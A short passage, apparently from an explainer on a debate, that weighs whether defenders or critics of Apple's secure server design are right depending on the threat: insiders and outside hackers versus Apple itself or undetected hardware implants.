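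Whether the defenders or the critics have the better case therefore depends largely on who the attacker is. If the attacker is a dishonest administrator or an outside hacker, the defenders can point to a design that removes ordinary access and to a serious flaw that an outsider found and Apple fixed. If the threat is Apple itself, or an implant that Apple's inspectors miss, the critics are right that users have almost no independent evidence about the hardware. Even mmastrac accepted that the system offers better protection against other attackers.
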